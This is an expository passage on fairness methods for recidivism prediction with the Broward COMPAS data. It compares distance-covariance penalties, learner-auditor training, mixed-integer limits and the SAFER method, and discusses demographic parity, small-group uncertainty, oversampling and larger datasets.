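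Only the fixed threshold classifies the tool as unfair, and it does not account for chance. The size-adaptive test's result of "no significant disparity" is also easy to misread, because the data are equally compatible with no gap and with a gap of 30 points. If the tool really labeled 63 percent of Hispanic women higher risk, the test would detect the disparity in only about 43 percent of test sets of this size.

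Herlihy and colleagues faced the same problem in the diabetes data. They found no detectable differences in false negative rates, but concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question and warned against reading the result as evidence of equal performance. Showing that a tool treats Hispanic women much like everyone else would require an interval for the difference that stays within a few points of zero, and the whole COMPAS file has too few Hispanic women for that.

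## Training models to give similar predictions across groups

Researchers can try to correct a disparity between groups by altering the data before training a model, changing how the model learns, or adjusting its predictions afterwards. Lee and colleagues chose the second approach because it lets them control how much accuracy they give up to reduce differences between groups. Researchers cannot use this approach to repair COMPAS itself, because its formula is secret. The results below are for new models trained to predict two-year recidivism or other outcomes.

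Training normally adjusts a model until its prediction loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the recorded outcomes, is as small as possible. The correction adds a second term, so that training minimises

prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty.

The penalty is larger when predictions differ more between groups, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose two groups of equal size have recorded reoffending rates of 50 and 40 percent, and the model knows nothing else about anyone. If the loss is the average squared error and the penalty is the squared gap between the groups' predictions, the best gap is 10 / (1 + 4λ) percentage points:

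| λ | Prediction for first group, percent | Prediction for second group, percent | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 46 | 44 | 2 |

The first small increase in λ reduces the gap the most, and no finite λ closes it completely. But as the gap shrinks in this example, the model understates the first group's recorded rate and overstates the second's.

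### A learner and an auditor

Penalizing differences for each attribute separately can leave large differences between combined groups. To address this, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, treated training as a game between two programs. The learner proposes a model, and the auditor looks for the group with the largest size-weighted gap. The learner trains again with an added penalty for predictions that widen this gap, and the auditor searches again. In the simpler of two versions, each program responds to the average of all the other's previous moves. The result is a collection of models, from which the computer picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical defendants could get different labels.

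Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, so they used ordinary regression as a shortcut. They tested the procedure on a communities and crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, not on COMPAS. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) then tested it on four datasets. The procedure converged quickly and greatly reduced unfairness with a mild loss of accuracy. Models corrected only for single attributes still treated groups defined by combinations of attributes very differently.

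### Distance covariance

Lee and colleagues use a penalty that needs no search for the worst group. It is called distance covariance, and it measures whether people who differ more in their protected attributes also tend to differ more in their predictions. For each pair of people i and j, let aᵢⱼ be the distance between their predictions and bᵢⱼ the distance between their attributes. Then

dCov² = mean(aᵢⱼ × bᵢⱼ) + mean(aᵢⱼ) × mean(bᵢⱼ) − 2 × mean(āᵢ × b̄ᵢ),

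where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are person i's average distances from everybody. In a whole population, the result is zero only if predictions and attributes are completely independent. Ordinary correlation lacks this property. If a model predicted high risk for the young and the old but low risk for people in between, the correlation between age and prediction could be zero. For samples, the researchers use a slightly adjusted formula that averages zero under independence, so it can sometimes come out just below zero.

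The made-up rule that labels every Black man and every white woman higher risk shows why the attributes have to go into the formula together. When gender, ethnicity and the label are each coded as 0 or 1, two people with different labels always differ in either gender or ethnicity, but not both.

| Attributes used | mean(a × b) | mean(a) × mean(b) | 2 × mean(ā × b̄) | dCov² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
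| Gender only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ethnicity only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

A penalty on gender plus a penalty on ethnicity would be zero for this rule. A penalty on the two together would not.

Distances also allow age to be used without dividing it into bands. A defendant of 24 is close to one of 26 and far from one of 60, whereas a boundary at 25 would put the 24- and 26-year-olds in different bands. Ethnicity has no natural order, so the researchers gave each defendant four yes-or-no columns, one per category, which puts any two different ethnicities the same distance apart.

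Scaling age, gender and ethnicity differently could produce a different model. The researchers rescaled age so that 18 became 0 and 96 became 1. If the penalty uses these rescaled values, a difference of 20 years counts as 0.26, a difference in gender as 1 and a difference in ethnicity as 1.41. Other scales could give age more influence.

### The joint and concatenated versions

The paper compares two penalties for several attributes. One, CCdCov, concatenates each person's age, gender and ethnicity into a single list and measures distances between the lists, as in the last row of the table above. Lee and colleagues show that CCdCov equals the sum of the separate distance covariances plus a term for combinations of attributes. In a simulation where the outcome depended only on a combination of two variables, both separate terms were close to zero, but the combination term was 0.047.

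The joint version, JdCov, treats the prediction and the three attributes as four variables and adds up every association among them:

JdCov² = associations between the prediction and each attribute
+ associations between pairs of attributes
+ associations among three or more of the variables.

The second line does not depend on the model. In the Broward dataset, Black defendants are younger on average than white defendants, so ethnicity and age are associated whatever the model predicts.

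According to Lee and colleagues, this makes JdCov unstable. Prediction and age taken together remain associated with ethnicity whatever the model predicts, so the penalty can never reach zero, and a large λ keeps penalizing the model heavily for an association that training cannot change. CCdCov avoids the problem because it leaves out associations among the attributes.

This explanation seems incomplete. Every term in JdCov that includes the prediction disappears once predictions are independent of all three attributes together. The remaining terms are constant, so they do not affect training. The problem more likely arises before predictions reach independence, when an association between age and ethnicity changes how strongly the terms for three or more variables penalise particular pairs of people.

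The instability was mild in the main experiment. The researchers' measure of differences between groups stopped falling at λ = 40 and was about 3 percent higher at λ = 80. In another experiment with a larger λ, predictions from the JdCov model began to rise with age in some groups, although recorded reoffending falls with age.

JdCov is not necessarily the worse choice when attributes are associated. On the Broward data, where age and ethnicity are associated, it was usually more accurate than CCdCov at low values of λ. The paper also tests both penalties on 100,000 motor insurance policies, where gender and region appear to be independent, and CCdCov was more accurate there at the same level of fairness.

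### Choosing λ

Lee and colleagues followed ProPublica's method for the smaller file, which has 6,172 people. They set aside 20 percent for a final test and split the rest between training and comparing values of λ. They tried values from 0 to 80 in steps of 5, ten times each from different random starting points. These values are large because the penalty is small. For the uncorrected model, CCdCov was 0.013, so at λ = 25 it would add 0.33 to a loss that is about 0.69 for a model that predicts 50 percent for everybody.

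They compared the resulting models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each group's distribution of predictions is from the overall distribution:

D = Σ (group's share of people) × KL(group's predictions, all predictions).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they match. The groups combine gender, four ethnicity categories and three age bands, which the researchers used for this calculation only.

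Comparing average predictions would miss some differences between groups. If every member of one group receives a prediction of 45 percent, while half of another group receives 10 percent and half 80 percent, the averages are equal but the predictions would lead to very different decisions. The researchers also rejected using significance tests to choose λ, because even a trivial difference is significant in a large enough sample, which would push λ too high.

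This table gives the divergence and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better for both.

| λ | Divergence, CCdCov | Squared error, CCdCov | Divergence, JdCov | Squared error, JdCov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.194 | 0.215 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.217 | 0.029 | 0.220 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.021 | 0.222 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 0.222 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
| 80 | 0.021 | 0.224 | 0.020 | 0.227 |

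Most of the reduction in divergence comes from the first small increase in λ, as in the example with two groups. The researchers chose λ = 25 for CCdCov and λ = 10 for JdCov, which gave almost the same divergence. They call this choice arbitrary, since no law or court rule sets a fairness requirement for such predictions. The choice also could not be based on a fairness measure alone, because a model that predicts the same risk for everyone has no divergence but is useless.

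### Results on the Broward data

The researchers ran the final test on the 20 percent of defendants they had set aside, about 1,235 people. UF is the share of the variation in predictions that lies between combined groups.

| | No penalty | CCdCov, λ = 25 | JdCov, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, percent | 66.3 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
| Squared error | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| UF | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.105 |
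| Divergence | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With CCdCov, the model classified about 38 more people wrongly than the uncorrected model did. This loss of three percentage points matters because predicting "no new offence" for everyone would already be right about 54 percent of the time in this file. The uncorrected model beats that by 12 points and the CCdCov model by nine. On squared error, CCdCov loses about a third of the uncorrected model's advantage over a constant prediction, and JdCov loses about a quarter.

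Because UF is a share of variance, its fall makes the change in a typical gap look larger than it is. The square root of UF is closer to the scale of the predictions. By that measure, typical differences between groups, relative to the overall spread of predictions, fell by about 40 percent with CCdCov and 35 percent with JdCov. The researchers' statistical tests showed that both models' predictions still depended on the protected attributes.

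This evidence gives little reason to prefer one penalty over the other. The JdCov model classified 18 more people correctly in the test set, which could be due to chance. CCdCov had the lower UF in the test set but the higher UF in the training data, 0.135 against 0.109 for JdCov.

The penalty's effect also depends on which attributes it covers. When it was applied only to white and non-white defendants, gaps remained between men and women and within the non-white group. When it covered gender and all four ethnicity categories, average predictions became similar for every combination of gender and ethnicity.

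These models were trained on records that include too many recidivists, so they learned inflated reoffending rates. The paper also wrongly describes the two-year period as starting at conviction.

### Fixed limits instead of a penalty

A penalty reduces differences without promising that any particular difference will be small. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, set a limit instead. Their method looks for the most accurate model that satisfies

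(share of all people who are in the group and have the negative outcome) × |overall false positive rate − group's false positive rate| ≤ γ

for every group. Mixed-integer optimisation is a way of solving problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as a label of 0 or 1. Given enough time, it can prove that a solution is the best possible.

One of the paper's datasets has 56 million possible groups, so writing out a limit for each would be impractical. The program starts without any of these limits. Whenever it finds a promising model, it searches for a group for which the model would break the limit, adds the limit for that group and solves the problem again. It never needed to add more than 47 limits.

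Němeček and colleagues used five datasets, all from California census data rather than COMPAS, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Lee and colleagues. With γ set to 0.01 for most datasets, the models of Němeček and colleagues kept almost exactly to the limit on the training data and mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit on new data. Accuracy fell modestly. On one dataset, software based on the learner and auditor procedure exceeded the limit even on the training data.

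The method has drawbacks for a file like Broward's. Its usual definition of groups requires age bands, and it scales poorly to complex models. The limit also weights each gap by group size. This is what γ = 0.01 would allow among the 6,172 defendants:

| Group | People who did not reoffend | Largest gap allowed, points |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 1,168 | 5 |
| Women under 25 | About 150 | 41 |
| Hispanic women | 56 | No limit |

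COMPAS's false positive rate for women under 25 is about 30 points above the overall rate, so it would satisfy the limit for them.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* criticises both this method and that of Lee and colleagues as "certainty-blind", because they act on a gap even when chance could explain it.

### The case for equal predictions

Lee and colleagues chose demographic parity mainly because it is easy to explain and implement. These reasons do not establish whether predictions of reoffending should be equal across groups whose recorded rates differ.

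The best argument for giving similar predictions across groups is that the records may be wrong. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that demographic parity is widely used where no objective record of the true outcome exists, including in legal frameworks. This arguably applies to Broward, whose records are of arrests and charges. In the earlier made-up example of unequal policing, 40 percent of each group reoffended, but the recorded rates were 30 and 20 percent. A model with equal predictions would put both groups at about 25 percent. That is too low, but the model would not rank one group above the other because of unequal policing.

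Predictions can also affect the records. Wu and colleagues describe how police return to places where crime was recorded and find more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. They report that predictive policing algorithms can produce this feedback loop even from randomly generated records. Equal predictions across groups would weaken the loop if risk scores influenced whom the police watched.

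But the argument justifies fully equal predictions only if policing explains the whole difference. In Barenstein's corrected figures, 43 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. For the true rates to be equal, police would have to catch Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones. This is possible, but the data cannot show whether it is true. If policing explains only half the gap, a model with equal predictions would understate the true difference instead of overstating it.

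### The case against

Equal predictions misstate risk wherever the recorded differences are real. If a model predicted the overall rate of 46 percent for each of these groups, its errors against the records would be:

| Group | Recorded as reoffending, percent | Error in prediction, points |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 25 | 60 | −14 |
| Men 25 or over | 45 | +1 |
| Women under 25 | 38 | +8 |
| Women 25 or over | 34 | +12 |

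Demographic parity would harm women, although it is meant to protect them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that treating women like men can overpredict their reoffending. Demographic parity goes further than ignoring gender, because it requires equal predictions for men and women even when their criminal records differ. COMPAS already overstates women's risk, and a new model that fully met this requirement would do the same. The models that Lee and colleagues selected meet it only partly.

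The policing argument is also weaker for gender than for ethnicity. To explain the recorded gap, police would have to catch male reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as female ones, and Bao and colleagues do not suggest in their critique of the file that this happens.

The case for similar predictions is even weaker for age. Age is one of the best predictors in the data, and everyone who lives long enough passes through each age group. Equal predictions would lower the estimated risk of young defendants and raise that of older ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that age may not belong among the protected attributes here, and say they included it to show that their method can handle a continuous attribute. They give no accuracy figures for a version without age, so readers cannot tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from suppressing a legitimate predictor.

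Leaving age out of the penalty would not fully separate the effects of age and ethnicity. Black defendants are younger on average, so a model that predicts more risk for younger defendants will also predict somewhat more risk, on average, for Black defendants. To equalise the averages by ethnicity, the model would have to offset this difference. The network takes ethnicity as an input, so it could do this by predicting less risk for a Black defendant than for a white defendant of the same age, with the same charge and number of priors.

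Correcting group averages can mean treating similar individuals differently, an objection Wu and colleagues discuss as "latent affirmative action". They think whether this is acceptable depends on the quality of the data and the aim of the policy. Lee and colleagues can also train a model without protected attributes as inputs, as European law requires for gender in insurance pricing. This removes the explicit difference in treatment, though calculating the penalty during training still requires everyone's attributes.

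Another drawback is that a prediction would no longer mean the same thing for everybody. *Man and machine* cites a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, which found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across ethnic groups, although three studies found lower validity for defendants of colour. If two groups with different recorded rates of reoffending had the same distribution of predictions, people with the same prediction would reoffend at different rates. A judge who saw "45 percent" would need to know the defendant's group to interpret it.

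### Equal opportunity as an alternative

Equal opportunity compares only people with the same recorded outcome, so unlike demographic parity, it allows a group that reoffends more often to be labelled higher-risk more often. Wu and colleagues use "equal opportunity" only for equal false negative rates, and call having both equal false positive and equal false negative rates "equalized odds".

For a tool as weak as COMPAS, the two goals are closer than the debate suggests. The share of a group that is labelled higher risk equals

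false positive rate + base rate × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

In ProPublica's two-year file, COMPAS labelled 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants higher risk. If both groups had COMPAS's overall false positive and false negative rates, the shares would be 48 and 44 percent. Equalising the error rates in this way would therefore shrink the gap from 24 points to four, and demographic parity would require closing the rest. The two goals would conflict more for a more accurate tool. If its predictions were perfect, both groups would have error rates of zero, but the shares labelled higher risk would differ by 12 points, the full gap in base rates.

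Equal opportunity does not solve the problem of women's overstated risk, since COMPAS already has almost equal error rates for men and women.

It also relies on the arrest records, though unequal policing may distort the false negative rate less than the false positive rate. In the made-up example, the police caught the same proportion of reoffenders at every score, so the false negative rate was 35 percent in both the true and the recorded figures, and only the false positive rate was distorted. The false negative rate would also be distorted if people with higher scores were more likely to be caught, which is plausible because past arrests raise the score.

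The better goal may depend on what happens to people with a higher-risk label. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) applies different measures to the COMPAS data for different stakeholders. One stakeholder wants equal outcomes across combined groups, whatever their base rates. Another wants people who will reoffend to have the same access to rehabilitation after release in every group, which means equal true positive rates. If the label leads to detention, the false positive rate matters more to the people it harms.

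Wu and colleagues would make such choices explicit by giving each kind of error a cost. Their proposal minimises

Σ (α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate) × group's share of people,

while keeping false negative rates within a tolerance of each other. A county that considered a needless detention twice as bad as a missed reoffender would set β to twice α. They concede that this balance is hard to strike in criminal justice.

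Lee and colleagues leave fairness goals other than demographic parity to future work. One could adapt their penalty by calculating it separately for people who reoffended and people who did not, but each calculation would then be based on fewer people. The 82 Hispanic women in the file, for example, would be split into groups of 26 and 56.

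## What small groups prevent training from correcting

A penalty on differences between groups has the least effect where the training data includes few people. In Lee and colleagues' corrected models, predictions became similar at most ages, but differences remained among the very young and the old in some groups. Their training data had about 5,000 people, of whom 71 were over 65. The most noticeable difference was among men of "other" ethnicity, only five of whom were over 65.

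The published charts do not show how well the correction worked by age for Hispanic women or women of "other" ethnicity, because the charts include only groups of at least 100 people. The researchers have released their code and data, so others could check.

The penalty also does little to make a model correct its predictions for a small group. If one group's predictions differ from everyone else's, and everyone else's are alike, distance covariance rises roughly with the square of that group's share of the data. Halving the group's share therefore cuts the penalty to about a quarter.

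The differences between groups that remain after training may reflect how often the outcome occurs in each group. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested five fairness algorithms on US census data. They ranked the groups by how often the outcome occurred in the data and by how often a model recognised it when it did occur. The two rankings were very similar, even for models trained with fairness constraints.

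### A stronger penalty, or copied records

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies, starting with a larger λ. In the CCdCov model, raising λ from 25 to 60 flattened predictions across most ages but left differences at the youngest and oldest ages.

The second remedy, called oversampling, was to copy records. The file has fewer than 20 Hispanic men at any single age, for example. The researchers duplicated training cases until every combination of age, gender and ethnicity in the training data had at least 30, then trained again with the original λ. Predictions for men of "other" ethnicity became steadier across ages. Both remedies made the predictions less accurate, as the average squared errors show:

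| | CCdCov | JdCov |
|---|---|---|
| Original λ | 0.2180 | 0.2203 |
| Larger λ | 0.2225 | 0.2214 |
| Original λ, copied records | 0.2333 | 0.2347 |

Predicting 46 percent for everybody would give an error of about 0.248. The original CCdCov model's error is 0.030 lower than that, and the error of the model with copied records is 0.015 lower, so copying the records removed about half of the model's advantage over a constant prediction.

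Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the stronger emphasis on fairness. Copying is another likely cause, because it makes one person's outcome look like a pattern. If the training data contain a single Hispanic woman aged 50, and she reoffended, the model trains on 30 Hispanic women aged 50 who all reoffended.

Copying cannot help with ages that are missing from the training data. Defendants aged 83 appeared only in the held-out cases, and the predicted risk for older Hispanic men stayed at zero. In the JdCov model, copying left a hump in the curve for Black women, which the researchers attributed to the group's small size. That explanation is doubtful, because the dataset has more Black women (549) than Hispanic men (427).

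### Fairness overfitting

A fairness penalty can make a model overfit, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new data. Suppose a model would identify 60 percent of reoffenders in every group if each group were large enough. One group has only ten reoffenders in the training data, and by chance the model identifies four of them. The penalty counts this as a gap of 20 percentage points and pushes the model to label two more of the ten as higher risk. At best the change affects only those two people, but it can also distort predictions for others like them.

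*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* demonstrates the problem with simulated data. The researchers created one large group and 34 small ones. In the large group, a model without a penalty should recognise 85 percent of the people who have the outcome. In 24 of the small groups it should recognise only 70 percent, so the gap to be corrected is real. The 12 smallest of these had about six people with the outcome in the training data. This is the average gap for those 12, in percentage points:

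| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| Plain penalty | 9.5 | 16.3 |
| SAFER | 8.7 | 12.9 |

The plain penalty, which adds up the squared gaps, seemed to halve the disparity, but most of that improvement disappeared on new data. SAFER, the paper's own method, kept more of the improvement with similar accuracy.

The simulation probably overstates how well SAFER works. All 24 disadvantaged groups had the same kind of disparity, so what the model learned from the larger groups also applied to the smallest. In a real county, a small group may have a kind of disparity that no larger group shares.

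### Measuring only what chance cannot explain

SAFER builds on a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval. If the interval contains zero, the excess is zero. The intervals come from Ferrara and colleagues' size-adaptive test. Two gaps in the share of defendants that COMPAS labelled higher risk show how it works:

| | Gap, points | 95 percent interval | Significant excess |
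|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −5 | −8 to −2 | 2 |
| Native American defendants | 27 | −3 to 44 | 0 |

Averaging the excess over all groups gives one score for a model. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the score reflects the size of the detected disparities, and it is less sensitive to chance than the gap between the best and worst groups. But the intervals are not adjusted for the number of groups, so some false alarms will add to the score.

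A low score can also mean that there is little data. If a county tested the same tool on fewer people, the intervals would widen and the score would tend to fall. The score therefore fails Himmelreich and colleagues' third condition for a fairness measure, which is that it must not reward anyone for collecting less data.

### How SAFER trains a model

SAFER cannot use the score directly as a training penalty, because labels flip suddenly at the cut-off and training requires quantities that change smoothly. It uses an approximation instead.

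It first counts higher-risk labels in a smooth way. Someone with a predicted probability well above 50 percent counts as almost one label, and someone well below it as almost none. At the paper's setting, a prediction of 60 percent counts as 0.88 and one of 40 percent as 0.12. Averaging the probabilities would work less well because it can understate the difference in labels between groups. If everyone in one group had a prediction of 60 percent and everyone in another had 40 percent, the averages would differ by only 20 points, even though everyone in the first group and no one in the second would get the label.

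The next step is a likelihood-ratio test. It asks how much better the counts fit if the group and everyone else have separate rates than if they share one:

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate rates − log-likelihood with a shared rate).

A gap counts as supported by the data if √Λ is above 1.96. Dividing the gap by √Λ gives approximately its standard error, and the threshold is 1.96 times that value. The main penalty applies only to the part of the gap above the threshold.

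Suppose a model recognises 40 percent of a group's reoffenders and 65 percent of 500 others. The gap is 25 points whatever the group's size, but SAFER treats it very differently depending on how many reoffenders the group has:

| | 10 reoffenders | 40 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| √Λ | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Threshold, points | 31 | 16 |
| Gap minus threshold, points | −6 | 9 |
| Strength of the correction, percent of full | 0.3 | 100 |

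This is the "gate" in the method. It opens gradually around the threshold instead of switching on at once.

SAFER holds the threshold fixed during each training step so that the model can't lower its penalty by making the estimate look more uncertain instead of reducing the gap. The likelihood ratio also avoids a weakness of the usual standard error, which shrinks towards zero when nearly everyone in a tiny group has the same prediction. In a test on census income data with a penalty based on that standard error, such groups made up 2.7 percent of the total but accounted for 99 percent of the penalty.

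The last part is a small term without a gate, equal to 0.003 times the average √Λ. As a gap shrinks towards its threshold, the gated correction fades and progress can stall. The ungated term keeps pushing. It acts on every group, including those whose gaps may be due to chance, so SAFER does not ignore unproven gaps completely. Altogether, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (average gated excess + ungated term).

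### Results on the Broward data

The version of the Broward dataset in this experiment has 4,966 people, all Black or white, and exactly half of them reoffended. It appears to be the OpenML file of 5,278 people with about 300 non-reoffenders removed to balance the two outcomes. Two ethnicities, two genders and three age bands make 35 groups, including those defined by only one or two of these attributes.

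The researchers used two variants, one with half the people for training and one with a fifth. They give the average group size in the smaller variant as 28 people, which is the 993 training cases divided by the 35 groups. But the groups overlap and each person belongs to seven of them, so the true average is about 199. The 12 groups defined by all three attributes average 83. Groups this large make the test much easier than one with Hispanic women would be.

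The main comparison used the larger variant. Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to the outcome that occurred. A lower score is better, and predicting 50 percent for everyone would score 0.693.

| | Log loss | Average significant excess, points |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | about 0.613 | 12.9 |
| SAFER | 0.6252 | 5.1 |
| Plain penalty | 0.6339 | 6.6 |

The log loss without a penalty comes from a smaller set of runs. By these figures, SAFER kept about 85 percent of the uncorrected model's advantage over a constant prediction, and the plain penalty kept about 74 percent. The paper describes both methods as at least halving the disparity, but the plain penalty left 6.61 points, just above the target of 6.46.

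SAFER leads by a small margin. The plain penalty was marginally better at ranking defendants by risk, so SAFER's advantage lies in the probabilities it assigns them.

The gate does not seem to cause that advantage. The researchers removed SAFER's parts one at a time in the variant with less training data, and removing the gate made no difference. Most of the 35 groups had gaps too large to be chance, so the gate was open for them anyway. Removing the smooth counting of labels raised log loss by 0.01 to 0.02 at the same level of disparity, which is about the size of SAFER's lead over the plain penalty. The ungated term also mattered, but only with a strong penalty. At λ = 100, the average excess was 1.8 points with it and 6.0 without it. Models with such strong penalties are hardly useful, though, since log loss had already reached 0.690 at λ = 20 in a separate set of runs.

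The gate did matter on a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, where almost no gap was large enough to rule out chance. As λ rose to 20, log loss stayed near 0.53 with the gate but climbed to 0.69 without it. Training without the gate therefore erased nearly everything the model had learned in order to correct gaps that might not exist.

This comparison covered only false negative rates, so it provides no evidence about the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported. SAFER can cover both kinds of error by adding a separate penalty for gaps among people who did not reoffend.

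### Real gaps that go uncorrected

A method that waits for evidence will leave some real disparities alone, and the SAFER researchers concede this. They simulated groups of different sizes, all with a true gap of 15 percentage points, and counted how often the evidence passed the threshold:

| People with the outcome | Gap passes the threshold, percent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 |
| 15 | 33 |
| 30 | 52 |
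| 80 | 85 |
| 120 | 95 |

The Broward file records about 26 Hispanic women as reoffending. If half of them were in the training data, SAFER would fail to detect a gap of this size about 70 percent of the time. The simulation compared each group with a very large population, so the true failure rate could be slightly higher.

An easier threshold would protect small groups better, but the model would then react to more chance gaps and lose accuracy. The researchers suggest treating a small group without a proven gap as unresolved and publishing its raw gap, size, confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Where there is reason to suspect harm, they would look at other evidence, such as which inputs a tool uses and how officials apply it. Such evidence exists for young women in Broward, because Northpointe's documented formula subtracts points for age regardless of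 gender.

The plain penalty, by contrast, acts on the gap for Hispanic women whether or not the gap is real, so it may push the model in the wrong direction. Whether that is worse than leaving a real disparity in place depends on what the predictions are for. In a bail decision, an uncorrected disparity can mean unnecessary detention, so waiting for strong evidence is hard to justify.

### Synthetic records

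Instead of copying real people's records, a common technique called SMOTE creates new records that lie between existing ones. If the training data included Hispanic men aged 75 and 88, SMOTE could produce one aged 83, but whether he reoffended would be a guess.

Synthetic records can make training more stable, but they contain no new information about the group. A thousand records derived from 18 young Hispanic women would still reflect only those 18. Synthetic records also cannot serve as test data, because they would narrow the confidence intervals without reducing the real uncertainty.

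Wang and colleagues also raise ethical objections. They compare some artificially generated photographs of faces to blackface, but see no equally clear objection to adding synthetic rows to tabular data like Broward's. They are warier of counterfactual records, which change a person's ethnicity and leave the rest of the record unchanged. Critics dispute whether such a change makes sense. For instance, a white woman's record relabelled as Hispanic would still contain an arrest history that partly reflects how police treated a white woman.

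None of these sources tests synthetic records on the Broward dataset, so how much they would help there is unknown.

### Learning about one group from others

Wang and colleagues suggest using what groups have in common. A model might learn about Black women from Black men and white women, who each share one attribute with them. To find out when this works, the researchers trained models on one group at a time, with the same number of people each time, and tested them all on Black women. The results measure how well each model ranked the women, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

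| Trained on | Income | Public health insurance | Travel time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 75 | 74 | 67 |
| White women | 77 | 71 | 63 |
| Black men | 75 | 73 | 64 |
| White men | 76 | 72 | 59 |

For income, the choice of training group hardly mattered. For health insurance and travel time, a model trained on Black women did best. Training on the best mixture of Black men and white women made up most of the difference for health insurance. It fell short for travel time, although those results were noisy.

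The method still needs data from the small group. The researchers used data on Black women to choose the best mixture and to check whether it had worked. The Broward data include only 82 Hispanic women, a small sample for either task.

The measure also leaves out how common the outcome is in each group. Wang and colleagues omitted this because a simple adjustment after training can correct it, but in Broward it is a large part of the problem. Among women aged 25 or over, 34 percent reoffended. Among men, the rate was about 15 percentage points higher for those under 25. A model that added these two figures to estimate the risk for young women would predict about 49 percent. Like COMPAS, it would overstate their risk, because their recorded rate was 38 percent.

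Sharing can also mean training on broad groups and testing on narrow ones. Wang and colleagues trained models with Asian people and Pacific Islanders as one group, two groups, or more than ten narrow groups, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They always measured gaps between the narrow groups. The most detailed training labels did not always produce the smallest gaps, possibly because the models overfitted. This is some reason to merge small groups during training, but not when reporting results.

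### Larger files

Data on more real people would help with both training and testing. One candidate is a file from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. *Bias and Fairness Evaluation of Predictive Models of Recidivism* (Abraham, 2026) describes it as covering nearly 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia, with three years of follow-up. The file also records employment and drug tests during parole, which the Broward file lacks.

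Georgia's file has 4.2 times as many people as the 6,172 in ProPublica's regression file. For a group with the same share of the file, margins of error would be about half as wide. This table assumes Broward's mix of people and a rate of 40 percent, and gives the number of people with the margin in percentage points:

| | Broward, 6,172 people | 26,000 people | 250,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic women | 82 (11) | 345 (5) | 3,321 (2) |
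| Hispanic women under 25, estimated | 18 (23) | 76 (11) | 729 (4) |
| Native American women | 2 (too few) | 8 (too few) | 81 (11) |

A one-third test set would contain about 79 Hispanic women who did not reoffend, instead of 19. The chance of detecting a true 20-point gap in their false positive rate would rise from about 40 percent to about 94 percent.

The Georgia file probably cannot provide this, because it covers parolees who had served prison sentences, whereas Broward's defendants were awaiting trial. Abraham's analysis also includes only Black and white people and puts everyone aged 48 or older into one band. Judging by that analysis, the file would give better estimates for young Black women but would not help with Hispanic women or defendants over 65, both small groups in Lee and colleagues' data.

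Court records from a whole state, such as Wisconsin, could supply many more people. Researchers would have to count people rather than cases, because one person's ten cases are not ten independent pieces of evidence. They would also need enough members of each group, which depends on the makeup of the state's population as much as on the size of the dataset.

No other dataset can show how COMPAS scored the 82 Hispanic women in Broward County, and a larger dataset would not remove the effect of unequal policing on recorded reoffending. Even with 250,000 people, the confidence interval for a group's recorded reoffending rate could be very narrow and still exclude the true rate.
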